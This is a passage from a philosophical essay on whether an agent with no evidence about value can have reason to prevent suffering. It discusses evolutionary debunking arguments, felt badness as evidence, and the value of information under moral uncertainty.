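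Berker disagrees. He thinks that third-factor explanations are more like the second argument, and that the second argument is no better than the first. Suppose we found a book of unknown origin about an undocumented period of history. Halfway through, there is a long account of how officials checked all books of this kind and destroyed the inaccurate ones. Berker says that the account gives us no reason to trust the book.

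Carlsmith thinks the example is a good one, but imagines a second book, in which we read that a king's monkey produced thousands of such volumes by jumping on a pen collection, and that this one happens to be completely accurate. If we knew that one of the two books was accurate, he would bet on the first. An unflattering account of its own origins makes a book less credible, even if a flattering one may not make it more so. He thinks the scientific account of our eyes is like the first book, and the scientific account of our values is like the second.

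This seems right, and McKay explains why the difference matters. Primates that misjudged causes or quantities tended to die young because of these errors. So truth helps explain primates' factual beliefs, but not their beliefs about value.

Berker could answer that we know about primates only through the faculties in question. That is a serious problem for someone who doubts everything, but the agent in the objection already knows every natural fact, including how it acquired its convictions. Rosie may have been entitled to trust her intuitions before she talked to Ed, as Berker thinks we are entitled to trust ours, but the agent is in her position after that conversation.

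### Vavova's reply and its limits

To show that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken, debunkers have to claim that the true moral beliefs differ from the ones that help us reproduce. Vavova concentrates on this claim in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*. Almost everyone accepts it. For example, having as many children as possible might spread our genes, but morality doesn't require us to do so.

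Vavova argues that debunkers must rely on moral beliefs to show that evolution didn't lead us to the moral truth. If debunkers let us rely on such beliefs, we can also rely on the belief that pain is bad. We can then see that some of our evolved beliefs are true and use those to correct the rest. If they don't let us rely on any moral beliefs, we can't tell whether the true ones differ from the adaptive ones, because we have no idea which are true.

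One objection is that we can recognise an unreliable method without knowing the right answers. If we try to find out who the nineteenth US president was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat, we have about a 2 per cent chance of getting it right. Vavova replies that we know this only because we know the draw has no connection with who was president. Debunkers need to show that evolution is similarly unconnected with moral truth, and she thinks they can't do so without making moral assumptions.

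In *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katzke replies that debunkers don't have to make moral assumptions of their own, because they can borrow their opponents'. Realists believe that morality is about more than spreading genes, so by their own standards they should worry that evolution has distorted their moral beliefs. But as Vavova says, a realist who bases that view of morality on other moral convictions can use those convictions to correct the distortions. Katzke's reply works only if something stops the realist from making these corrections.

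Vavova's argument is a strong defence against the charge that our convictions are probably wrong. Premise 2 is a different claim, that our convictions aren't evidence, and an agent that accepts it thinks they are exactly as likely to be right as wrong. As Vavova describes the debate, a debunker should treat beliefs as innocent until proven guilty, unlike a traditional sceptic, who presumes them guilty. Both standards are for deciding whether someone may keep a belief, and an agent that is 50 per cent confident that suffering is bad has no belief to keep. Vavova grants that her argument doesn't vindicate our moral beliefs.

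She also considers an argument closer to Carlsmith's, which starts from the claim that facts about value have no effects. She objects mainly that it isn't really about evolution, that it applies only to non-naturalists, and that it threatens mathematics too. These are good reasons for an evolutionary debunker to avoid the argument, but they matter much less to an agent that accepts non-naturalist realism and wants to know whether to trust its convictions.

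### Where should the agent start?

When p and q are equal, the probability does not change. An agent that starts at 50 per cent stays there, as does a person who starts out 95 per cent confident that suffering is bad, so the debate is largely about which starting probabilities are permissible.

Many realists begin with their convictions. They think pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad than good. If Ed had drawn Rosie's scoring rule from a hat containing a trillion rules, she would have to give helium one chance in a trillion. But these realists point out that no lottery chose the facts about value, so they don't have to give every possibility the same chance.

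Carlsmith replies that there was no draw for the digits of pi either, yet nobody is entitled to be confident that the billionth digit is 9. He admits that it is hard to say what probabilities Rosie should give to the rules that could be in the envelope, but he doubts that she can therefore choose any probabilities she likes. He also suspects that her high prior for helium isn't really a prior, because it seems to come from her experience of finding helium important. After Ed's story, that experience no longer counts as evidence. The same suspicion applies to someone who says they are 95 per cent confident, before any evidence, that suffering is bad.

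Starting at 50 per cent isn't neutral either, since it depends on a disputed principle of indifference. But someone who starts there at least avoids counting a conviction as evidence after agreeing that it isn't.

Debunking arguments may change surprisingly little for people who start from their convictions. In *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) imagine someone who is 99 per cent confident that pain is bad and 1 per cent confident that it is neutral. A debunking argument might reduce the first figure to 30 per cent, but it shouldn't reduce it to zero, because nobody should be certain that the argument is sound. They argue that the lost confidence should go to the view that pain is neutral rather than good. When there is no reason to think otherwise, the simplest view is that something is neither good nor bad. That is why we think this about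 having an odd number of hairs on one's left shin, and the same would go for pain.

Suppose preventing pain is worth +1 if pain is bad and 0 if it is neutral. If the probability that pain is bad falls from 99 to 30 per cent, the expected value of preventing it falls from 0.99 to 0.30, so preventing it is still worthwhile. A small probability that pain is good makes little difference, because it only cancels an equal probability that pain is bad. With 30 per cent on "bad" and 2 per cent on "good", the expected value is 0.28.

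But this person started out thinking that pain was almost certainly not good. Mogensen and MacAskill say that the idea that pain is good has "basically zero inherent plausibility". That judgment is also a conviction, so an agent that has set all its convictions aside can't use it. Such an agent may conclude on grounds of simplicity that pain is probably neutral, but it will split the remaining probability evenly between "bad" and "good".

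### Direct insight into value

Our convictions would clearly be evidence if one kind of realism were true. The older *rational intuitionists* held that people can grasp some truths about value directly, and that people believe pain is bad partly because it is bad. On this view, people would be less likely to believe that pain is bad if it were not, so p would be greater than q.

A comparison with mathematics makes insight into value less mysterious. Mathematicians believe there is no largest prime because there isn't one, even though numbers don't seem to cause anything. Carlsmith says he would worry if he learned that he believed this only because Merkel associated it with peach strudel. He thinks non-naturalists who want to know anything about value should accept some form of insight, although he doesn't think they should be non-naturalists.

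Some realists hint that people may accept certain moral principles because they are true. Parfit suggests that evolution can explain why people condemn incest but not why so many accept the golden rule, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer say something similar about concern for everyone's welfare. Carlsmith considers this a risky bet against science. Even if evolution doesn't explain the golden rule, some other natural cause might.

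If people have insight into what is valuable, it should have visible effects. We expect intelligent aliens to agree with us about prime numbers, or to persuade us that we are wrong. Carlsmith argues that insight into value should likewise lead independent inquirers to agree, whatever values they start with. Aliens who eat their babies should eventually see that this is wrong, and a robot trained to maximise helium might reason its way to valuing happiness instead. Realists who hope that evolution happened to give us true convictions about value have no reason to predict this, and they expect the same behaviour from aliens as a nihilist would.

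Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that insight exists. It puts the probability that independent inquirers would agree at 80 per cent if insight exists and 20 per cent if it doesn't. If they agreed, its confidence in insight would rise to about 31 per cent. If they disagreed, it would fall to about 3 per cent.

What the aliens agreed about would also matter. Almost any evolved creature will dislike injury, so if they thought pain was bad, that would be weak evidence. Concern for strangers on other planets would be stronger evidence, because it brings no obvious reproductive benefit.

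Human agreement is harder to interpret, because all humans share ancestors and most cultures have influenced one another. People also disagree a great deal. McKay notes that many liberal convictions, such as the belief that women are entitled to education and sexual freedom, don't catch on easily in many parts of the world, even among people who think hard about morality. Intuitionists can say that self-interest or custom often clouds insight. But the more disagreement their view allows for, the less any agreement would support it.

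Still, the agent doesn't need to be confident that insight exists. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that it has no insight and would have a 0.9 chance of being convinced that suffering is bad whatever the truth. It is 10 per cent sure that it has insight, which would leave this chance at 0.9 if suffering were bad but cut it to 0.1 if suffering were good. Then its overall chance of being convinced is 0.9 if suffering is bad (p) and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if suffering is good (q). Finding itself convinced raises its confidence that suffering is bad from 50 per cent to about 52, so relief has a small positive expected value.

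The agent should also consider the possibility of a faculty that works backwards, so that people are usually convinced that suffering is bad when it is good. If it gives this the same 10 per cent, p and q are equal again and the tie returns. Most people would find a backwards faculty much less likely than one that works. But we know about faculties from cases like eyesight, where creatures that saw things wrongly tended to die.

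## Does the experience of suffering show that it is bad?

Debunking arguments assume that the badness of suffering is separate from our belief in it, so the connection between the two needs explaining. Someone who has just burned a hand may feel that there is nothing to connect. The pain seems bad in itself, not a sign of something bad happening elsewhere, and anyone who has it can apparently tell. Looking at a purple fence, by contrast, doesn't seem to reveal any reason for there to be more purple.

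If the experience of suffering shows the sufferer that it is bad, then premise 2 of the objection is false, and preventing suffering is more likely to be valuable than painting things purple. This reply depends on four claims.

1. Suffering has a felt badness.
2. An experience that feels like that really is bad, and someone who has had it can know this.
3. It is bad whoever has it, and not only from the sufferer's point of view.
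4. Anyone who can prevent it has a reason to do so.

The agent with the purple paint already wants to promote whatever is valuable, so it will accept the last claim if it accepts the others.

### Badness as a feeling

Hewitt (2008), who later published as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, defends all four claims in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*. She thinks value is more like redness as we experience it than like the charge of an electron. In her view, all pleasant experiences share a felt quality, which is intrinsic goodness. Pain, fear, despair and the taste of a food one dislikes share the opposite quality, which is intrinsic badness. She calls these qualities *normative qualia* (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). She holds that the unpleasantness is itself the badness, not a representation of some further badness outside the mind, and that everything else is good or bad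 only because of the experiences it causes.

Hewitt imagines a scientist making an inventory of everything in human experience. After listing the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist reaches two qualities that nobody could describe accurately without calling one good and the other bad. If she is right, some descriptions of the world are also evaluations. An agent that knew every natural fact, including how everything feels, would then know what is valuable.

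Moore would object that we can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. Hewitt thinks the question only seems open because we confuse it with others. Someone who asks whether the pleasure of smoking is good may be thinking of lung cancer, which bears on whether the pleasure is good all things considered but not on whether it is good in itself. Our associations also mislead us. A person who once fell ill after eating oysters may find them disgusting for years, though there is nothing wrong with oysters. Hewitt thinks many moral disagreements arise this way, because people with different experiences learn to associate good and bad feelings with different things.

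### Patients who don't mind their pain

Some people report feeling pain that they don't find unpleasant. Lee writes in *Metaethical Experientialism* that people with *pain asymbolia*, a neurological disorder, say they have pain sensations that don't hurt. Hewitt describes similar reports from patients who have taken morphine, had a lobotomy, or suffered damage to a brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex. Patients on morphine say that the drug mainly stops them caring about the pain, rather than taking it away.

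The philosopher Richard Hall thinks such cases prove that pain is not intrinsically bad, since the sensation can remain after the negative reaction has gone. Christine Korsgaard similarly argues that lying down helps with pain without changing the sensations, which would be odd if the painfulness were in them.

Hewitt agrees that the bare sensation of a burn or a stab isn't bad. But she thinks ordinary pain also includes a feeling of badness, and that morphine removes this feeling. Patients on morphine are not counterexamples to her view, because they no longer have the feeling she says is bad. An agent that accepted her view could prevent just as much badness with a drug that stops people minding their pain as with one that removes the sensation too.

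It is harder to show that the missing component is a feeling. Austen Clark thinks it is only a disposition to avoid the sensation. If so, there is no felt badness to notice. Hewitt replies that avoidance and felt badness can occur without each other. People with severed spinal cords may pull a leg away from something harmful while reporting no pain. She also cites a patient who smiled and laughed when a researcher stimulated her brain with electrodes, until one day she angrily said that she was fed up and didn't enjoy it at all.

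The electrode case is weak evidence, since the patient may have enjoyed the stimulation at first and then tired of it. The spinal reflexes show that felt badness is more than withdrawing a limb, but Clark could still identify it with an urge in the brain. Hewitt's best example may be newborn babies. They can't plan an escape from pain or understand that one is possible, yet most people believe that pain feels bad to them. Clark could say that babies have a simple urge for the sensation to stop, but it is natural to think such an urge feels like something too. Asymbolia can't settle the matter, because both sides expect the sensation to be separable from minding it.

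### Street's dilemma about pain

At the end of her 2006 paper, Street argues that realists can't use pain to escape her general argument about evolution. She asks them whether a sensation has to bother the person who has it in order to count as pain.

If a sensation can be a pain without bothering the person who feels it, someone could enjoy pain. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to like the sensation. He still has reason to let the leg heal, because he wants to walk, but it is implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. If a sensation must bother someone to be a pain, Street says, its badness depends on that person's attitude towards it, which is what anti-realists believe.

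Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, replies that Street conflates four states of mind: disliking a sensation, feeling moved to stop it, believing that one has a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. Animals that can't form such beliefs can still be in pain, so pain doesn't require the beliefs, though it may well require dislike. But realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel claimed only that value is independent of what anyone judges to be valuable, not that it is independent of which sensations creatures dislike. Skarsaune therefore defines realism about pain as the view that a person in pain who judges "this pain isn't bad" is making a mistake, except perhaps in rare cases.

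Hewitt would add that the patient on the miracle drug has lost the feeling of badness, so nothing in his experience is bad. When the feeling is there, it is bad whatever he later thinks about it.

Even if pain is bad only when someone minds it, it doesn't follow that pain is bad only because someone thinks so, and to that extent the replies succeed. But they only defend realism about pain against a charge of inconsistency, and an agent with no evidence needs more than that. Skarsaune argues that if pain is usually bad for the sufferer, evolution has pushed many of our beliefs about value towards the truth, and that if it isn't, many or most of those beliefs are false whatever evolution did. He doesn't try to prove that pain is bad, so the agent still has to find out whether it usually is.

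### From feeling bad to being bad

Neil Sinhababu thinks we can find out whether suffering is bad by looking inward. *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (Sinhababu 2015) begins with reasons to give up nearly all our moral beliefs. In one of its examples, from the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. When people disagree about an objective moral question, at least one side is wrong. Sinhababu concludes that because moral disagreement has been so common throughout history, moral error must have been common too, and that most of the ways people form moral beliefs are unreliable. Agreement doesn't show that the remaining beliefs are reliable. Perhaps every culture teaches that people should look after their elderly parents, but that may be because parents have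 a lot of influence over what children learn.

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu makes one exception, for *phenomenal introspection*, which means examining an experience to see what it is like. He says introspection is a reliable way to learn that our experiences of sound have volume, and also that pleasure is good. The same would apply to the badness of suffering.

The comparison with volume is the weak point in Sinhababu's argument. Introspection could be excellent at detecting volume and still be useless at detecting value. Its success with sounds supports the argument only if an experience has value in the same way that it has volume.

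Carlsmith doubts that the experience of suffering shows that it is bad. He is willing to grant that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that we know our own experiences unusually directly, but all we know directly about agony is that it feels bad. He imagines a nihilist who agrees with this but still denies that agony *is* bad, in the sense that there is reason to prevent it. She takes "feels bad" to describe an experience, much as "feels warm" does.

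Non-naturalists have particular trouble answering her, because on their view agony would feel exactly the same if it weren't bad. They could say that introspection also reveals the badness, but introspection would then be a kind of rational insight, and people claim such insight into many other values.

Carlsmith illustrates this with the case of Phoebe, who has stated in writing that nobody may connect her to an experience machine. Allan, a hedonist, kidnaps her and connects her anyway. She now has a more pleasant life, surrounded by simulated people she believes are real. Wendell, a neighbour, is convinced that what Allan did was wrong, regardless of its effect on total pleasure. If Wendell can tell by insight that his hot bath is good, it is hard to see why he couldn't also tell by insight that overriding Phoebe's refusal was wrong.

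Hewitt has a simpler answer because she isn't a non-naturalist. If badness just is the feeling, whoever knows the feeling knows the badness. Carlsmith replies that her argument then depends entirely on her definition. Wendell can learn by introspection how his bath feels, but not that "good" means feeling like that. Another serious problem with the definition is that it makes it incoherent to say that some pleasure isn't good in any respect. Lee sides with Hewitt about pain but rejects this part of her view. He thinks that denying that pain is bad is false but not incoherent.

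Lee defends *metaethical experientialism*, the view that facts about which experiences are good or bad follow from facts about what those experiences are like. On this view, anyone who knows how agony feels is in a position to know that it is bad, without needing a separate premise. He invites doubters to heat a skillet for three minutes, press a hand against it for several seconds, and ask themselves whether anyone having that experience would be having a bad one. He aims to show that the ordinary view is a reasonable starting point and that no argument forces us to abandon it, though he doesn't expect this to convince a determined sceptic.

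In one of his arguments, a demon has made you hallucinate all your life. On learning this, you might conclude that there was never a red tomato in front of you, but you would hardly conclude that nothing bad happened when you were in pain. The badness therefore seems to be in the experience itself, whereas a tomato is outside the experience, so the experience can misrepresent it.

Lee also considers a *hedonic invert*, whose pains hurt as much as ours do but who concludes from how pain feels that it is good. Some philosophers think that a perfectly rational person could believe that killing for fun is permissible. Lee says that even these philosophers tend to think the invert has reasoned badly. His explanation is that the invert already has the knowledge that justifies believing that pain is bad.

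If pain is bad, the demon story helps to locate its badness, but the nihilist denies that pain is bad. The invert is stronger evidence against nihilism, though evolution could explain why we find the invert so strange, since creatures that hate pain as much as we do will struggle to take seriously the idea that it is good.

Someone who uses evolution to debunk our belief that pain is bad asks what we would have believed if it had not been bad. Lee replies that this question doesn't arise, because someone who knows how pain feels can't conceive of pain not being bad. On his view, q in the earlier calculation (the chance that we would be convinced that suffering is bad if it were good) would have no meaning. But the nihilist says that she can conceive of pain not being bad.

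Lee admits that he hasn't explained why facts about feelings settle facts about value, but he points out that people accept that facts about particles settle facts about tables and rivers even though they don't agree on why. This comparison seems to make his view look more plausible than it is. Someone who knew how every molecule in a glass of water was moving could work out that the water was liquid, and nobody who followed the reasoning would deny it, whereas the nihilist knows how a burn feels and still denies that it is bad.

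Most of the dispute is about this move from feeling bad to being bad, and whether the move works depends heavily on what value is. Lee thinks his view is incompatible with non-naturalism, because value facts that follow from natural facts are presumably natural facts too. An agent certain of non-naturalism would therefore learn nothing about value from its own agony unless it also had some kind of insight. An agent that thinks non-naturalism is only likely to be true has to allow some chance that Hewitt and Lee are right.

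### Other people's suffering

Even if agony is bad for the person in agony, it might give nobody else a reason to act. Skarsaune's premise covers only the sufferer. Hewitt goes further, arguing that when we are in pain we feel that this should not be happening, and that the feeling includes nothing about who should stop it. Babies have this feeling before they have any idea of action. If the feeling is bad, anything that would prevent it is useful to that extent, and a stranger may be as well placed to prevent it as the sufferer.

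Hewitt admits that other people may introspect and reach a different conclusion, so she adds an argument about personal identity. Parfit imagined someone replacing his own cells, a few at a time, until all of them were copies of Greta Garbo's. There is no point at which he clearly stops being Parfit. He concluded that a person's identity over time consists of connections that come in degrees, with no deeper fact behind them. Hewitt argues that without a deeper fact, it is hard to see what could make a pain matter only to the person who feels it. An egoist could reply that a person's reasons weaken as the connections weaken and never extend to strangers.

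This matters less to the agent with the purple paint, because it has no special interest in its own welfare. The agent needs only Lee's modest assumption that whatever is bad for someone makes the world worse.

A more ambitious argument is that nobody who fully understood another person's suffering could be indifferent to it, let alone enjoy it. Philosophers sometimes imagine an ideally well-informed Caligula, who knows exactly how his victims feel and delights in it. If the argument is sound, such a person could not exist.

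The argument starts from the idea that fully understanding an experience means having it vividly in mind. Two people might both think about Job as he bites into a mealy apple. One remembers how such apples feel in the mouth and tells himself, in words, that Job is having that experience. The other imagines Job's own experience of the bite, as a reader absorbed in a biography might. Only the second grasps experientially that it is happening to Job.

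If Caligula imagines Job's agony in the same way and enjoys it, the enjoyment becomes part of his overall state of mind. Suppose Job's state is at −10 on some scale of unpleasantness and Caligula's delight adds 4. Caligula is then at −6, so what he has in mind is milder than Job's agony. Indifference would dilute it too. So if he forms any attitude towards the agony while fully understanding it, he must be against it. A further premise of the argument is that whatever every fully informed mind would be against is objectively bad.

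The conclusion about Caligula may be right, but the reason has little to do with value. Pleasure can't be added to an exact copy of agony without changing the copy. By the same reasoning, nobody could fully understand total despair while feeling hopeful about it, but that doesn't prove that people in despair are right to have no hope. Caligula could also understand Job's agony perfectly for a moment without forming any attitude to it. A non-naturalist has no obvious reason to accept the added principle, since every fully informed mind might oppose suffering even if it were good.

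### Would enough knowledge make any agent moral?

Michele Campolo makes the still broader claim that any conscious agent with enough knowledge acts morally. For this to be true, the agent's knowledge has to include facts about value, and knowing those facts has to motivate it to act. Hewitt's view doesn't guarantee that motivation. She thinks that feeling one's own pain reliably motivates one to stop it, but she allows that a rational person could know all about other people's pain, and have a reason to help, without caring.

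It is also unclear how the agent would get the knowledge. An agent without values, like Yudkowsky's AI with no goals, has no reason to look for them. A defender of Campolo's claim could answer that a creature capable of pain doesn't have to look, because it feels and minds pain without seeking it out. But a conscious agent might experience only colours and sounds and mind none of them, and then nothing in its experience would motivate it. The defender could insist that this agent doesn't yet have enough knowledge. In that case the claim is little help in predicting which agents will act morally, unless it comes with an account of how they get enough.

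### An agent that has never suffered

The purple-paint problem assumes that the agent knows what each animal feels, but an agent that has never suffered may not know what suffering feels like. Hewitt thinks nobody could convey the feeling of badness to someone who had never had it, just as nobody could convey colour to a person blind from birth. Frank Jackson gives the example of Mary, a scientist who knows all about colour vision but has spent her life in black-and-white surroundings. When she first sees a blue sky, she seems to learn what blue looks like. An agent could likewise know everything about nerves and whimpering and still learn what pain feels like when it is first burned.

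Guy Kahane argues that anyone who doesn't know how pain feels isn't in a position to know that it is bad. Lee finds this plausible. An agent could think of pain as whatever state makes dogs whimper and pull away, and reason about it accurately, without knowing what is supposed to be bad about it. If so, the agent might be right that nothing it has observed is evidence about value, even though someone with a burned hand would be wrong to say the same.

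The agent could still ask those who have suffered. Nearly all of them will say that suffering is bad. They would say this if their experience showed them that it is, but they would probably also say it if evolution had merely made them hate the feeling. The agent is in much the same position as the one that gave insight into value a 10 per cent chance. If it thinks experience might reveal value, what people tell it should raise its confidence that suffering is bad slightly above 50 per cent.

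### If the reply only partly succeeds

All this can affect what an agent should do even if the agent isn't convinced by it. Suppose an agent that has suffered is 90 per cent confident that suffering has a felt badness. If it does, the agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that what feels bad is bad for the sufferer, and if that is also true, a 60 per cent chance that it is bad for the world too. The probability that all three claims are true is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108. If preventing suffering is worth +1 when they are all true, and every other possibility cancels with its opposite, then preventing suffering has an expected value of about +0.11, while painting things purple still has an expected value of zero.

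The direction problem returns if the agent gives equal probability to a mirror image of Hewitt's view, on which the quality we feel in agony is intrinsic goodness. The value of relief then goes back to zero. Hewitt would say that the mirror view misdescribes the feeling, since a person in agony finds nothing in it that "good" could describe. The nihilist would say that the feeling is neither good nor bad, and that we add both labels ourselves. But the two views cancel out only if they are exactly equally likely. An agent that finds the mirror view half as likely as the original would still value relief at about +0.05.

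Purple has no comparable advantage. Some people enjoy looking at it, but on Hewitt's view the enjoyment would have the value, and the paint would only be a means to it. If the neighbours loved purple, the agent would have some reason to paint the fence, but it would have to weigh their pleasure against the suffering it could prevent instead.

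## Can the agent keep its options open and find out later?

An agent that has never suffered can burn a finger and learn what pain is like. More generally, an agent that doesn't know what is valuable can stay alive, save its resources, and try to learn what is worth promoting before it commits. If this works, premise 3 of the objection (that no act would lead to evidence about value) is false, and at least one policy is better than acting at random.

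Bostrom (2013) recommends something similar for humanity in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He thinks our understanding of value may be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, preserving our ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it has great *option value*. The forum wiki entry *Option value* defines the term as the value of being able to delay a decision. The idea came from finance, and environmental economists apply it to irreversible choices.

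Human extinction would end our ability to find out what is valuable, and a well-meant mistake might too. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might pick a terrible future that looked best at the time. He would rather we first became much more knowledgeable, better at cooperating and technologically stronger, without corrupting our values.

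### What information is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it acts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, explain it with an ice-cream seller who can rent a beach stall for $10. He will make $50 from sales if it is sunny and nothing if it rains, and he thinks each is 50 per cent likely. Without a forecast he should rent the stall, for an expected profit of $15. With a perfect forecast he would rent it only on a sunny day, which raises his expected profit to 0.5 × $40 = $20, so the forecast is worth $5 to him. The forecast would be worth nothing if he were going to rent the stall regardless.

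They argue that we can value moral information in the same way. Suppose the agent faces the earlier choice between relieving suffering and painting a fence, with even odds that relieving suffering is worth +1 and painting is worth −1, or the reverse. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.

Now suppose inquiry would give the agent a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. If the signal favours relief, the agent should become 60 per cent confident that relief is good, so relief is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The same holds for paint if the signal favours paint, so inquiring and then acting has an expected value of 0.2. In general, a signal that is right with probability r, where r is at least 0.5, is worth 2r − 1. This is 1 for a perfect signal and 0 for one that is right half the time. A signal that is right only 40 per cent of the time is also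 worth 0.2, provided the agent knows this and acts on the opposite hypothesis.

An agent whose acts tie can use much weaker evidence than most people can. In another example from *Moral Uncertainty*, the head of a foundation can spend $10 million on malaria nets or on campaigns to get hens out of cages. She expects the nets to provide 100,000 years of healthy life. She is 99 per cent sure that the hens' conditions don't matter, but if they do, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million such years. She should pay up to $3.7 million to learn whether they matter. If she thinks the philosophical literature gets such questions right 90 per cent of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 75 per cent it is worth about $300,000, and at 70 per cent it is worth nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever she read. The agent with the fence, whose acts tie, would gain a little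 even from a signal that was right 51 per cent of the time.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Let E stand for the possible results of an observation, and let EU(A | E) be the expected value of act A after result E. Then

Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(A | E).

On the left, the agent looks first and then picks the best act for the result it sees, while on the right it picks one act for all results. Looking first can't do worse, because the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking. It does better unless one act is best whatever the result. In the fence example, relief is worth 0.2 after one signal and −0.2 after the other, so always choosing relief averages 0. Choosing after the signal gives 0.2 both times.

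Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result decades earlier in a note he never published. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases that violate them. In the simplest, you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you would enjoy the novel more. Before you choose, someone offers to tell you who the villain is. The information is free, but it would spoil the novel.

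In another case, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about their contents, and has put a dollar in that box. A friend offers you a note that is 90 per cent likely to name the right box. If you ignore the note, you will get the dollar, and if you follow it, you can expect only 90 cents. Ahmed and Salow conclude in *Don't Look Now* that looking first is good advice only when it makes your act depend on the answer to a question. Here, your act already matches the dollar's location without the note, because the psychologist placed the dollar according to what you would do. But the uninformed choice of an agent with a symmetric prior has no connection with what is valuable, so the agent loses nothing by letting a signal decide.

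### Evidence that never arrives

The example assumes that a signal exists and is right more than half the time. Carlsmith's robot Rosie, whose scoring rule is in a sealed envelope, shows why this assumption matters. If Ed were going to read her the rule in a hundred years, and she could still act on it, she would have an excellent reason to save her resources until then. But she would gain nothing by saving them if nobody would ever open the envelope. Carlsmith argues that refining her intuitions wouldn't help in that case either.

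An agent that has no evidence about value yet, but could find some, should therefore inquire. If such evidence is impossible, every signal is right half the time and inquiry is worth 0. Bostrom's wiser humanity, or the superintelligence that the young Yudkowsky wanted to build, could learn more from weak evidence than we can, but even they could learn nothing from a signal that has no connection with the truth.

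Bostrom thinks we already know something about value, so he doesn't discuss whether evidence about intrinsic value is possible, and he doesn't need to. He says people will generally agree, for instance, that a miserable existence in a wrecked ecosystem would be a dismal failure. Non-naturalists who deny that we have insight into value face a harder problem, because on their view a million years of study would help us no more than refining her intuitions helps Rosie.

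But an agent may be unsure which kind of world it is in. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that no evidence about value is possible, and sees a 5 per cent chance that inquiry would produce a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time. Inquiry is then worth 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. That is tiny, but everything else the agent could do is worth 0. A defender of the objection must therefore either be certain of premise 3 or find something that cancels the 0.01.

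A faculty that works backwards, so that it is wrong more often than right, could also cancel the evidence of our convictions. If the agent gives another 5 per cent probability to a source that is right only 40 per cent of the time, and can't tell the two sources apart, inquiry is again worth 0. More inquiry might not help the agent tell them apart, because independent inquirers whose faculties worked backwards would also agree with one another.

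So the agent must think that inquiry is at least slightly more likely to lead towards the truth than away from it. This is an assumption about value, or at least about how minds come to know it, and an agent that is evenly divided about that too gains nothing by waiting. But it is a much weaker assumption than the agent would need to act now. The agent can stay just as unsure about suffering, as long as it thinks a faculty for recognising value is more likely to exist than one for getting it backwards.

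### What if inquiry is bad in itself?

Frankena's list of intrinsic goods includes knowledge, so inquiry might be valuable for its own sake. But an agent with a symmetric prior must think it just as likely to be intrinsically bad. If inquiry is worth +5 in itself on one value function, it is worth −5 on the opposite function, which is equally likely to be correct. The two values cancel in expectation, as they do for every other act.

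The usefulness of inquiry doesn't cancel out, because inquiry is useful whether relief is good or bad. The signal will usually lead the agent to relieve suffering if relief is good, and to paint the fence if relief is bad. The table leaves out any value that inquiry has in itself.

| | If relief is good and paint is bad | If relief is bad and paint is good | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve suffering now | +1 | −1 | 0 |
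| Paint the fence now | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Follow a signal that is right 60% of the time | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Follow a signal that is right 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the intrinsic value of inquiry added back, following the better signal is worth 5.2 on one hypothesis and −4.8 on the other, which still averages 0.2. The proof that every act has an expected value of zero assumed that an act's consequences are equally likely whichever value function is correct. That assumption fails once the agent's behaviour depends on evidence about value. The same reasoning applies to survival and saving. Existing for another thousand years might be good or bad in itself, and those possibilities cancel, but being around to use the signal is an advantage whatever the signal favours.

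The table also applies to agents with imprecise beliefs, who have no definite probabilities. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to such agents under the plausible existing rules for how they should choose. Yet following the better signal is worth 0.2 on either hypothesis and a coin toss is worth 0, whatever probability the agent gives to relief being good. Even an agent whose probability covers the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent can see in advance that following the signal would be better than tossing the coin.

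Because of belief inertia, the agent's probability will still cover the whole range after the signal arrives, so nothing in its beliefs will then favour doing what the signal suggests. It would have to commit beforehand to following the signal.

### Who will act on the answer?

Information is worth nothing to an agent that won't act on it. *Moral Uncertainty* points out that the forecast is worth nothing to the ice-cream seller if he is too lazy ever to rent the stall. Its formula assumes an agent that reliably does what it judges best. If there were a 25 per cent chance that the agent with the fence would do the opposite of what it had learned, inquiry would be worth 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1, and at 50 per cent it would be worth nothing.

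Bostrom hopes to avoid this by keeping our values uncorrupted, which he says would make humanity more likely to want to realise human values. But an agent that accepts premise 2 has no reason to think that human values are the right ones. It needs to preserve its wish to promote whatever is valuable, and its willingness to change course when it learns what that is. For example, if suffering turns out to be good, someone who has spent a century protecting their hatred of suffering will have preserved the wrong value.

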